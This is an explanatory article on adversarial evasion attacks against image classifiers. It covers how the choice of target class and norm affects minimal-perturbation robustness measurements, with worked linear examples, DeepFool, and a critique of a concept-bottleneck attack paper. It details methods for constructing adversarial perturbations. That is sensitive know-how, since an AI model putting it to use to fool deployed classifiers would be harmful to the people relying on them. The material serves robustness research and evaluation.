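# Choosing the target class in adversarial attacks: the runner-up label or every alternative

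## Scores, target classes and the smallest change that alters a label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives it the wrong label. A typical example is a photograph with faint noise added, which looks the same to a person but which the classifier labels as a different object. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies making such inputs as an "evasion attack". Its history of the subject includes work from 2004 on the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples. Szegedy's group also showed that deep neural networks were vulnerable.

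Much of this research uses attacks to measure how robust a classifier is. Researchers look for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it, and they count the classifier as robust if only large changes succeed. When there are more than two labels, the attacker has to choose which wrong label to aim for, and that choice affects the measurement.

### A classifier as a list of scores

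*PySCIPOpt-ML* (2023), which describes software for placing trained models inside optimization problems, uses the example of a classifier for handwritten digits. The input is a square grid of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the output is ten numbers, one for each digit. In MNIST, the standard collection of such images, the grid is 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers.

In general a classifier with K classes computes K discriminant scores, $g_1(x), \dots, g_K(x)$, and the highest one decides the label. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack*, states the rule for a course at Purdue University: $x$ belongs to class $i$ if $g_i(x) \ge g_j(x)$ for every other class $j$. Those K-1 comparisons fold into one,

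$$\max_{j \ne i} g_j(x) - g_i(x) \le 0,$$

because if the strongest rival does not exceed class $i$, no rival does.

A neural network's raw scores are called logits. Many networks then apply softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use separate notation for logits and probabilities, whereas Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the term "discriminant function" for the probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the winner and the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest score) are the same either way. But it changes the distances between scores, so "score" here means the logit unless a source uses something else. The score gap of a rival class is the original class's score minus the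 rival's, both measured on the unaltered image.

A white-box attacker knows the whole network, so they can see these scores and compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs. Some receive the scores, and others receive only the final label. An attacker who sees only the label cannot read off the runner-up directly.

### Measuring the change

Write $x_0$ for the original image and $r$ for the perturbation, the list of amounts added to its pixels. The altered image is $x = x_0 + r$, and its pixels must still lie between 0 and 1. Two norms, or measures of size, matter most:

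$$\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_d^2}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max(|r_1|, \dots, |r_d|),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Turning one black pixel fully white has size 1 in both. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of only 0.1 but an L2 size of 2.8. Some of the work with exact solvers uses a third measure, the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. The choice also bears on targets, since the class that is closest in one norm need not be closest in another.

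Attacks come in two main formats, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, set side by side. A minimal-perturbation attack solves

$$\text{minimize } \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x_0 + r) \ne \text{label}(x_0),$$

and returns a distance for each image. A fixed-budget attack turns the problem round. The attacker sets a maximum size $\varepsilon$ and solves

$$\text{minimize } L(x_0 + r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \le \varepsilon,$$

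where the loss $L$ is a number that is high while the classifier is right and falls as it approaches a mistake. For each image the answer is yes or no: the attack either changed the label within the budget or did not. The share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly is its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$.

Each format can be converted to the other. Given the distances, one can count how many exceed any chosen $\varepsilon$. To find a distance with a fixed-budget attack, Cinà and colleagues run the attack repeatedly, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success until they have bounds on either side of the critical budget, then narrow the interval by binary search, with ten runs in all. Chan adds a version with no separate budget, in which the attacker minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for not yet reaching the target class.

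### Any wrong label, or one in particular

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce the one label the attacker chose in advance. Chen and colleagues define success in each case by the sign of a single quantity. If $y$ is the original class and $t$ is the target, an untargeted attack succeeds when $\max_{j \ne y} g_j(x) - g_y(x)$ is positive, and a targeted attack succeeds when $g_t(x) - \max_{j \ne t} g_j(x)$ is positive.

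Some attackers choose a target class because they care which mistake the network makes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, an attack that only lowers confidence in the right answer may make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls such errors uninteresting and instead targets the class the network considers least likely, which can make it label a dog as an airplane. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, says that attackers commonly target either the most likely wrong label, which may be the easiest to reach, or a random wrong label.

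Many people who only want to measure robustness still pick a target class, even though any wrong label would serve their purpose. They do this because "some wrong class wins" is a condition that can be met in several ways. For a digit, any one of the nine other classes could score higher than the original. Standard optimization tools are much better at handling conditions that must all hold than conditions where any one is enough.

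In a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the images that receive label $t$ are those that satisfy K-1 linear inequalities. Chan points out that this set is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) but its complement is not. An untargeted attack has to land in such a complement, the region outside the original class. In a convex set, a point is the closest to the original image if no small move within the set brings it closer. Outside the original class, there may be a different closest point across each boundary, so finding the smallest change requires comparing them.

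Exact solvers handle the same difficulty with extra variables. A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem made of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1, and these variables encode the "or". Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the untargeted condition as a maximum over the wrong labels. They give each of those labels a 0-1 variable and require exactly one of the variables to equal 1, which marks the label that attains the maximum. They can leave out any label whose highest possible score lies below the lowest possible score of another. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, proposes computing $\max(0,\, g_j(x) - g_y(x))$ for each wrong class and requiring the sum to exceed a small positive number. The sum is positive only if at least one wrong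 class outscores the original, but each of the K-1 terms still needs a mixed-integer encoding. If the attacker fixes a target and asks only that it overtake the original class, one linear inequality between the two scores is enough.

The problem remains hard even with a fixed target. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the search for the smallest perturbation as non-convex and NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks grow. Fixing the target removes the choice between classes at the output, but not the either-or choices inside the network, such as whether each ReLU unit is active.

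Gradient methods have a separate problem. They need a slope to follow, but the predicted label stays constant and then jumps. Cinà and colleagues give this as the reason gradient descent cannot solve the minimal-perturbation problem directly. Attackers therefore use a loss function instead. Some losses only push down the original class's score, without specifying another class. Another common choice, the margin loss, subtracts the highest wrong score from the original class's score. Of the wrong classes, only the one with the highest score at each step affects the gradient, so an untargeted attack with this loss still pushes toward one particular class at each step.

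### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Once an attacker has chosen a target class, "success" could mean several things. Let $y$ again be the original class and $t$ the chosen wrong class.

- (a) The target beats the original class: $g_t(x) \ge g_y(x)$.
- (b) The target beats every other class: $g_t(x) \ge g_j(x)$ for all $j \ne t$.
- (c) At least one class beats the original: $\max_{j \ne y} g_j(x) \ge g_y(x)$.
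- (d) Every class beats the original: $\min_{j \ne y} g_j(x) \ge g_y(x)$.

Some authors write > in place of ≥. The two differ only at an exact tie, which a minute further step breaks.

Suppose the original image shows a 9 and the attacker wants it labeled a 4. After the perturbation, the 7 has a score of 7, the 4 has a score of 6, the 9 has a score of 5, and every other digit has a lower score. Condition (a) holds because the 4 scores higher than the 9. Condition (b) fails because the classifier labels the image a 7. Condition (c) holds because the label is no longer 9, and condition (d) fails because seven digits still score lower than the 9.

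Condition (a), the pairwise constraint, is the easiest to impose. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) uses it to find the smallest L1 change, with the second-likeliest class as the target, and shows a 9 that becomes a 4. *FormuEvo* (2026) imposes the same single inequality but describes the task as making the network "predict a specified wrong label", which requires condition (b). In the example above, the pairwise constraint would accept an image that the classifier labels as a 7. That image still gets a wrong label, so the mismatch matters only if the attacker specifically needs a 4.

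The K-1 inequalities of condition (b) are the dominance constraints. *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017) imposes a stricter version. Each digit d must be classified as (d + 5) mod 10, so a 0 becomes a 5 and a 6 becomes a 1, and the target digit's activation must be at least 20 percent larger than any other digit's.

Condition (c) is the true untargeted condition. An attack can handle it either by encoding the maximum directly or by exhaustive targeting, which means attacking each wrong class in turn, with (a) as the requirement, and keeping the best result. Carlini and Wagner see an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for exhaustive targeting. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to proofs of robustness. For each wrong class $j$, the method finds the lowest value that $g_y(x) - g_j(x)$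 can take within the budget. A positive value means that class $j$ cannot outscore $y$, so if the value is positive for all K-1 wrong classes, no attack within the budget can succeed.

Hardly anyone wants condition (d), which puts the original class last, but it is the extreme case of a useful family of attacks that push the true class out of the top k predictions. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) and *GSBA^K* (2025) both study this family. With ten digits and a single true label, k = 1 gives condition (c) and k = 9 gives (d). Condition (d) also appears by accident in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020), which defines the untargeted attack by $g_i(x) - \min_{j \ne i} g_j(x) \le 0$, where $i$ is the original class. Read literally, the formula requires every other class to score at least as high as the original, but the caption of the figure next to it allows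 the attack to end anywhere outside the original class, which is condition (c). Replacing the minimum with a maximum would make the formula match the caption.

The phrase "including all the alternatives" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean adding the other classes as constraints, as in (b), so that the target gets the highest score, or adding them as candidate targets, as in (c), so that the attacker does not miss an easier mistake. Adding constraints can lengthen the smallest perturbation but never shorten it, while adding candidates can shorten it but never lengthen it. An attacker who must pass off a 9 as a 4 needs the constraints, while a researcher measuring how far the 9 is from any misclassification needs the candidates.

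### What a poor target does to the measurement

A successful perturbation is at least as large as the smallest one that would succeed, so an attack gives an upper bound on robustness. Carlini and Wagner warn that this bound may be useless if the attack is weak. An attack can be weak because it aims at the wrong class, and this error always makes the model look more robust than it is. Suppose that the smallest L-infinity change that alters the label of a certain 9 is 0.08, which turns it into a 7, and that turning it into a 4 takes 0.12. A minimal-perturbation attack aimed only at the 4 finds a distance of 0.12 at best, 50% more than the true minimum. With a fixed budget of 0.10, the same attack fails and the image counts as robust, although a perturbation within the budget would have changed its label.

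The nearest class, the one that the smallest perturbation can reach, need not be the runner-up. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that the score gap shows only how much a rival class must gain on the top class, and that rivals also differ in how fast they gain as the image changes. The best target depends on the attack as well as on the image. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) attacked 1,000 images with every wrong class as a target and recorded which target needed the smallest perturbation. For images of the digit 9, the easiest target was most often 7 for one of its algorithms (42 percent of cases) and 4 for another (63 percent).

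A poor choice of target is only one reason a model can look more robust than it is. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, blame fixed losses, optimizers and step sizes for over-optimistic evaluations, and they found smaller perturbations on 12 supposedly robust models by adjusting those settings. According to NIST, the field has a history of defenses that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Unlike these other weaknesses, a poor choice of target has an obvious remedy, which is to try every class. With K classes, this takes K-1 attacks per image, or nine for a digit and 999 for an ImageNet photograph.

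## The linear classifier: computing the best target exactly

Attacking every wrong class is slow on a neural network because each attempt requires running an optimizer. On a linear classifier each attempt takes a single division, so an attacker can compare all K-1 wrong classes and find the nearest one exactly.

The scores of a linear classifier have the form

$$g_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the list of pixel weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant called its bias. With $y$ again the original class, write the score gap of a rival class $k$ as $\Delta_k = g_y(x_0) - g_k(x_0)$, which is positive for every wrong class.

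### From a score gap to a distance

A perturbation $r$ changes the difference between the two scores by a fixed amount per unit of movement:

$$g_y(x_0 + r) - g_k(x_0 + r) = \Delta_k - (w_k - w_y) \cdot r.$$

Class $k$ catches up with $y$ once $(w_k - w_y) \cdot r \ge \Delta_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(w_k - w_y) \cdot r$ is at most $\|w_k - w_y\|_2 \|r\|_2$. Any perturbation that lifts $k$ level with $y$ therefore has a length of at least

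$$d_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\|w_k - w_y\|_2}.$$

One perturbation has exactly this length and succeeds:

$$r_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{\|w_k - w_y\|_2^2}\,(w_k - w_y).$$

So $d_k$ is the L2 distance from the image to the boundary between $y$ and $k$, and $r_k$ is the perpendicular step onto that boundary. Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, derives the same step for two classes from the distance between a point and a plane. With only two classes there is nothing to choose. For more, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, compute the ratio for every wrong class and take the smallest:

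$$t^* = \arg\min_{k \ne y} \frac{\Delta_k}{\|w_k - w_y\|_2}.$$

The best target is thus the class with the smallest ratio, which need not be the class with the smallest gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the set of inputs with label $y$ as a polyhedron, with the image inside it and the rival classes behind its faces. The smallest perturbation that changes the label takes the image through the nearest face. Their attack on neural networks repeats this calculation at every step, using the network's gradients in place of the weights.

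*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proves the same result as a lemma, but its formula has two slips. The numerator, $(w_k - w_y) \cdot x_0$, omits the biases and has the opposite sign to the gap. If all the biases were zero, minimizing the formula as written would select the farthest class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid both problems by using the absolute difference between the full scores.

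The rule takes very little computation. The norms $\|w_k - w_y\|_2$ do not depend on the image, so an attacker can compute them once for each pair of classes (45 pairs for ten digits, 499,500 for a thousand classes) and reuse them for every image. For each image, the attacker then only has to compute the K scores and do K-1 divisions.

When all the biases are zero, an equivalent rule uses angles. Every boundary then passes through the origin, and the distance from $x_0$ to a boundary is $\|x_0\|_2$ times the sine of the angle between $x_0$ and that boundary. Since $\|x_0\|_2$ is the same for all classes, the nearest boundary is the one that makes the smallest angle with $x_0$. *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) states the rule in this form.

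### An example with four classes

In this example, an "image" has two pixels, both starting at 0, and for now they can take any value. The classifier has four classes. The original class $y$ has weights (0, 0), so its score is 3 whatever the pixel values.

| Class | Weights | Score at (0, 0) | Gap | Norm of weight difference | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | (0, 0) | 3 | | | |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
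| C | (2, 1) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.236 | 0.783 |
| B | (0, 4) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The order of the distances is the reverse of the order of the scores. The runner-up A is the farthest class, and B, which has the lowest score, is the nearest. Raising the second pixel by 0.5 is enough to make B's score equal to $y$'s. Measuring robustness by attacking only the runner-up would give a distance twice the true one.

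### How far off the runner-up can be

The error has a limit that depends only on the norms. Write $n_k$ for $\|w_k - w_y\|_2$, let $n_{\max}$ be the largest of these norms, and let $s$ be the runner-up. Since the runner-up has the smallest gap, every wrong class $k$ satisfies

$$d_k = \frac{\Delta_k}{n_k} \ge \frac{\Delta_s}{n_k} \ge \frac{\Delta_s}{n_{\max}}.$$

This holds for the nearest class too, so the optimum $d^*$ is at least $\Delta_s / n_{\max}$. The runner-up's own distance is $d_s = \Delta_s / n_s$. Dividing one by the other gives

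$$\frac{d_s}{d^*} \le \frac{n_{\max}}{n_s}.$$

In the example, the bound is 4/1 = 4, but the actual ratio is 2 because B's gap is also twice A's. The bound is exact when the class with the largest norm has the same gap as the runner-up.

$n_s$ can be tiny. If the classifier gives two classes nearly the same weights, their scores rise and fall together, and closing even a very small gap between them can take a very large perturbation. This could well happen with two breeds of dog, where the similarity that makes one breed the runner-up for a picture of the other could also make it a poor target.

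An attacker can use the same inequality to skip classes. After finding a boundary at distance $d$, they can ignore any class whose gap is larger than $d \, n_{\max}$, since its distance must be larger than $d$.

If all the norms are equal, the bound is 1 and the runner-up is always a nearest class. Trained networks can come close to this condition in their last layer, which is itself a linear classifier acting on numbers called features that the earlier layers compute. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) presents evidence that the weight lists of the classes tend toward equal lengths and equal angles late in training. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) gives the limiting arrangement: K vectors of the same length $m$, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. The difference between any two of them then has the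 squared length

$$\|w_j - w_k\|_2^2 = 2m^2 \frac{K}{K-1},$$

which is the same for every pair. Measured in features, then, the runner-up would be the right choice.

Attackers usually change pixels, though, and the earlier layers respond more strongly to some pixel changes than to others. Suppose the two inputs of the four-class example are features. Changing one pixel moves the first feature by the same amount, and changing another moves the second feature by a tenth as much. In terms of pixels, the weights become (1, 0) for A, (2, 0.1) for C and (0, 0.4) for B, and the distances become 1.00, 0.874 and 5.00. B goes from nearest to farthest, although the last layer is unchanged. Equal norms in the last layer therefore don't guarantee equal norms in terms of pixels.

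Ordering classes by score is easy to confuse with ordering them by boundary distance. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* describes an attack that pushes the true class out of the top k by moving toward the k nearest boundaries at once, along the sum of the unit vectors that point to them. The printed algorithm, however, sorts the classes by score and takes the first k rivals. For k = 2 in the four-class example, those rivals are A and C, but the two nearest boundaries belong to B and C.

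### Requiring the target to win

The distance $d_k$ comes from the pairwise constraint, condition (a), which only requires the target to score at least as high as the original class. That is why the attack on A does not end in A. The step to A's boundary is (1, 0), where $y$ and A both score 3 but C scores 3.25, so the classifier labels the image C. C's score had already equaled $y$'s when the first pixel reached 0.875, so an attacker who checked the label along the way could have stopped there, with a smaller change than the one computed for A.

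An attacker who really needs the label A has to add the dominance constraints, condition (b). Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, identifies the search for the shortest L2 perturbation under them as a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers handle well. Here the inequalities are

- A beats y: $r_1 \ge 1$
- A beats C: $r_1 + r_2 \le 0.75$
- A beats B: $4r_2 - r_1 \le 1$

Together, the first two constraints require $r_2 \le -0.25$. The shortest solution is (1, -0.25), with length 1.031. The attacker has to lower the second pixel to keep C's score from exceeding A's, even though this doesn't raise A's score. For C and B, the dominance constraints don't lengthen the perturbation, because the pairwise step toward each class already gives that class the highest score, tied with $y$.

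Condition (d), under which every wrong class must score above $y$, requires a still longer perturbation. Class A requires $r_1 \ge 1$ and B requires $r_2 \ge 0.5$. The shortest perturbation that does both is (1, 0.5), which also puts C above $y$. Its length is 1.118, more than twice the 0.50 that is enough to change the label. The misprinted untargeted condition in Chan's lecture would require this longer perturbation.

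These relations hold for any score functions, not just linear ones, and for any norm and any limits on the pixel values, provided that the shortest perturbations exist.

For a fixed target $t$, any perturbation that satisfies (b) also satisfies (a), because $y$ is one of the classes that $t$ has to beat. The dominance constraints therefore never enlarge the set of perturbations available to the attacker, so the shortest perturbation that satisfies (b) is at least as long as the shortest one that satisfies (a).

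Now let the target vary. If (a) holds for some wrong class $t$, then at least one class beats $y$, which is condition (c). Conversely, suppose that (c) holds, and let $t$ be the wrong class with the highest score after the perturbation. It scores at least as high as $y$ and at least as high as every other wrong class, so (b) holds for that $t$, and therefore (a) does too. "(a) for some target", "(b) for some target" and (c) all describe the same set of perturbations. Writing $D_a(t)$, $D_b(t)$ and $D_c$ for the lengths of the shortest perturbations that satisfy each condition,

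$$\min_{t \ne y} D_a(t) = \min_{t \ne y} D_b(t) = D_c.$$

In the example, the pairwise lengths are 1.00 for A, 0.783 for C and 0.50 for B. The dominance lengths are the same except for A's, which is 1.031. The minimum is 0.50 either way, so someone who tries every class can leave out the dominance constraints without changing the result. If they try only the runner-up, A, leaving out the constraints gives a better estimate, since 1.00 is closer than 1.031 to the true minimum.

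We can also show directly that the nearest class never needs the extra constraints. Suppose the shortest pairwise perturbation toward the nearest class ended at a point where some third class scored higher than $y$. If the scores change continuously, that third class must have tied with $y$ earlier on the straight line from the original image. Stopping there would have been a shorter successful attack, so the target would not have been the nearest class.

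Condition (d) means that (a) holds for every wrong class at once. Meeting it therefore takes a perturbation at least as large as the pairwise attack on the farthest class, which is at distance 1.00 in the example. With only two classes, all four conditions are the same.

### The nearest class depends on the norm

So far, we have measured the perturbation in L2. Suppose instead that each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$, or $\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. To raise class $k$'s score relative to class $y$'s as much as possible, the attacker changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up where $w_k - w_y$ is positive and down where it is negative. This reduces the gap between the scores by $\varepsilon \|w_k - w_y\|_1$, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute weight differences. The $L_\infty$ distance to the boundary with class $k$ is therefore $\Delta_k / \|w_k - w_y\|_1$.

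When the perturbation is measured in the $L_p$ norm, the denominator uses the $L_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. L-infinity therefore pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself. This follows from Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues change the choice of target to match the norm. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) shows that the ratio is exact for linear classifiers.

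Because the denominators change, the winner can change as well. Take two rival classes that both have a gap of 1:

| Weight difference | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.884 | 0.625 | 1.25 |

The first class is nearer in L2 and L1, and the second is nearer in L-infinity. Changing a second pixel by the same amount does not increase the L-infinity distance, which favors a class whose weights differ from the original's at many pixels. The effect can be large in real images, because for a digit with 784 pixels, two weight differences with the same L2 norm can have L1 norms that differ by a factor of up to 28, the square root of 784. Someone who reports robustness in both L2 and L-infinity should choose the target separately for each.

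The limits on pixel values can also change which target is nearest. Suppose that the second pixel in the four-class example can rise by only 0.2. Class B depends entirely on that pixel and can now gain at most 0.8 of the 2 points it needs, so no allowed perturbation reaches it. The unrestricted step toward C is (0.7, 0.35). Cutting its second entry to 0.2 leaves C with a score of 2.85, short of 3. The exact solution moves the first pixel further to make up the difference, which gives (0.775, 0.2) with a length of 0.800. C is now the nearest class.

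Hein and Andriushchenko solve this restricted problem exactly for L1, L2 and L-infinity. They do the calculation for every wrong class and keep the smallest result. Each calculation takes time proportional to $d \log d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, mostly to sort the pixels by when they reach their limits. The simple ratio is no longer enough to pick the target because it doesn't include how far each pixel can change. The attacks they compared with their method were computed without the limits, and the result was then clipped to the allowed range.

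For nonlinear classifiers, Hein and Andriushchenko turn the ratio into a guarantee. The weight difference becomes the difference between the gradients of the two scores, which varies from point to point. They therefore take its largest value anywhere within a radius $R$ of the image. The label cannot change within the distance

$$\min\left\{ \min_{k \ne y} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max_{\|z - x_0\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_k(z) - \nabla g_y(z)\|_q},\; R \right\},$$

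and they choose $R$ to make this as large as possible. Again the minimum runs over all rivals, and a class with a large gap can set the limit if its score can rise quickly. On networks with one hidden layer, using the largest gradient difference near the image gave guarantees up to eight times larger than using a single bound for the whole input space.

The maximum over the neighborhood is essential because a ratio that uses gradients only from the original image is an estimate and can be too large. Suppose a rival's gap is $1 - r - r^2$ after the image moves a distance $r$. The gap initially shrinks at a rate of 1, so the ratio predicts that it closes at a distance of 1, but it closes at about 0.618.

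### Two formulas for attacking concept bottleneck models

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, applies the linear case to concept bottleneck models, which label an image in two stages. A neural network first estimates a value between 0 and 1 for each of a list of concepts that people can understand, such as whether a bird has a curved beak. A classifier, often linear, then computes the class scores from these values alone. Sridhar's model has 312 concepts and 15 bird species. The attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the concept values that makes the classifier choose a target species $t$. Sridhar calls this attack surface "previously unexplored", although *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes 2023 work that attacked such models through the input image, targeting both concepts and labels.

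Sridhar states the problem with the full dominance constraints:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_t - w_k) \cdot \delta \ge \beta_k + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } k \ne t,$$

where $\beta_k$ is class $k$'s initial lead over the target and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. In matrix form, the constraints are $A\delta \ge b$, with one row for each class other than the target. Sridhar then offers two closed-form solutions:

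$$\delta_{\text{single}} = \frac{\beta_y + \epsilon}{\|w_t - w_y\|_2^2}(w_t - w_y), \qquad \delta_{\text{multi}} = A^{\dagger} b.$$

The single-constraint formula is the perpendicular step from the start of this section, plus the margin. It handles only the pairwise constraint, and Sridhar recommends it when only the margin against the true class matters. The other formula uses the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $A^{\dagger}$, a generalized matrix inverse, and Sridhar presents it as respecting all the class boundaries at once.

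The pseudoinverse solves equations, but the problem consists of inequalities. When the rows of $A$ are independent, as 14 rows of 312 numbers normally are, $A^{\dagger}b$ is the shortest vector that satisfies $A\delta = b$ exactly. Every other class's score then ends up exactly $\epsilon$ below the target's. The score of a class that started far behind has to rise until it almost ties, even though the original problem allowed it to stay where it was.

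With only the classes y, A and B from the example, $\epsilon$ set to 0 and B as the target, the inequality problem has the solution (0, 0.5), with length 0.50. A still scores 2 at this point. The pseudoinverse also requires A to tie with B, which moves the first coordinate by 1 for no benefit and gives (1, 0.5), with length 1.118.

Sometimes the two problems have the same answer. With the classes y, A and C and the target A, both give (1, -0.25), because both rivals are tied with the target at the true optimum. If the rows are independent, the pseudoinverse solution is optimal exactly when every entry of $(AA^{\top})^{-1}b$ is at least 0. A negative entry means that the formula is raising the corresponding rival's score toward the target's instead of holding it down.

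In the limit of zero margin, the equations require all the classes to have the same score, whichever one the attacker targets. The pseudoinverse therefore returns the same perturbation for every target, so the attacker gains nothing by trying them all.

If there are more constraints than coordinates, the formula can fail to change the label. With all four classes of the example, A as the target and no margin, there are three equations in two unknowns and no exact solution. The pseudoinverse returns the least-squares solution (0.643, 0.393), where $y$ still has the highest score.

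This affects Sridhar's robustness measure, which is the smallest $\|\delta\|_2$ over all targets. With the single-constraint formula, taking this minimum is the ratio rule, and it gives the exact untargeted distance apart from the margin and the limits on concept values. With the pseudoinverse, it gives roughly the distance to a tie among all 15 species, which is at least as far away as condition (d). Sridhar's algorithm returns the pseudoinverse result, with the single-constraint formula as an option "for efficiency". Sridhar does not compare the two formulas or state which one produced the reported norms.

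The reported norms are hard to reconcile with the ratio rule. Sridhar proposes a defense, SPECTRA, that rewards large perturbation norms during training. As the weight on this reward increases, the reported norm rises from 0.46 to 14.30 and then to about 4,250, while accuracy falls from 72.2% to 70.2% and then to 61.6%.

Concept values lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 concepts can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. If the classifier assigns one species to some list and a second species to another, the boundary between those species must pass through the allowed range, and every allowed list is within 17.7 of it. The exact distance is therefore at most 17.7 for any image of a species that the model ever predicts, which includes at least the 61.6% of images that the model labels correctly. Sridhar also reports an attackability score, the average of one divided by the distance.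 Over the same images, exact distances would keep that score above about 0.034, but the reported value rounds to 0.000.

These largest norms cannot be the shortest distances to a wrong label. The distance to a tie among all 15 species, or to one badly chosen species, could be that large. Whatever the cause, 4,250 is not evidence that an attacker would need a change that large.

Sridhar also argues that a longer concept perturbation must need a longer pixel perturbation, but the earlier example with features and pixels is a counterexample. A is farther away than B in features (1.00 versus 0.50), yet reaching it takes a smaller pixel change (1.00 versus 5.00). Sridhar's weaker result does hold. If the network never changes the concepts by more than $L$ times the change in the pixels, then a concept change of length $\|\delta\|_2$ needs a pixel change of at least $\|\delta\|_2 / L$. This gives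 a lower bound for each target but does not show which target is nearest in pixels.

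## DeepFool: choosing the target again at every step

In a neural network, gradients take the place of the pixel weights, and they change as the image changes. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al.) therefore applies the ratio rule to a linear approximation of the network, perturbs the image, and applies the rule again to a new approximation.

Write $x_i$ for the image after $i$ steps. For every wrong class $k$, the algorithm computes how far the class now trails the original class $y$, and the gradient difference that shows how quickly it could catch up:

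$$\Delta_k(x_i) = g_y(x_i) - g_k(x_i), \qquad v_k = \nabla g_k(x_i) - \nabla g_y(x_i).$$

In the linear approximation, the boundary with class $k$ is flat and lies at a distance of $\Delta_k(x_i) / \|v_k\|_2$. The algorithm takes the class $t$ with the smallest ratio and moves straight to its boundary:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{\Delta_t(x_i)}{\|v_t\|_2^2}\, v_t.$$

If the network still gives the original label, the algorithm repeats the process from $x_{i+1}$. Once the label changes, it adds up the steps and multiplies the total by 1.02. It adds the extra 2% because the steps tend to end on the boundary, where two classes tie. On a linear classifier the first step is exact, so DeepFool returns the smallest perturbation plus 2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough on the networks they tested.

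### When the target changes midway

Both parts of the ratio depend on the current image, so the class with the smallest ratio can change from one step to the next. Suppose that an image has two pixels, both starting at 0 and free to take any value, and that after a change of $(r_1, r_2)$ two rival classes trail the original by

$$\Delta_A = 1 - r_1 + 0.4\,r_1^2, \qquad \Delta_B = 1.2 - r_2.$$

At the start, the ratios are 1 for A and 1.2 for B, so DeepFool steps toward A and lands on (1, 0). The linear approximation put A's boundary there, but A still trails the original class by 0.4 and now gains only 0.2 per unit of movement, so its ratio has risen to 2. B's ratio is still 1.2, so DeepFool switches to B and ends at (1, 1.2), where B ties with the original class.

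That perturbation has a length of 1.562 before the overshoot. The shortest one is (0, 1.2), with length 1.2, because A never comes closer than 0.375 to the original class and only B can replace it. DeepFool's perturbation is 30% longer than necessary because it changed the first pixel while targeting A, then switched to B.

In this example A is also the runner-up. An attacker who committed to the runner-up would never succeed, and one who attacked A and B separately would find the true minimum. Choosing the target again at each step lets the attack recover from a bad first choice, but it doesn't remove the perturbation already added in pursuit of that target.

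Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe their algorithm as greedy and say it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current image to a linearized boundary, but the attacker wants the shortest route from the original image to a real one. With only two classes, the steps amount to Newton's method for finding a zero of a function. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli prove in *SuperDeepFool* (2023) that, in this case, the steps converge to a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one, if the gradient changes slowly enough and the boundary is close enough.

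### The original results

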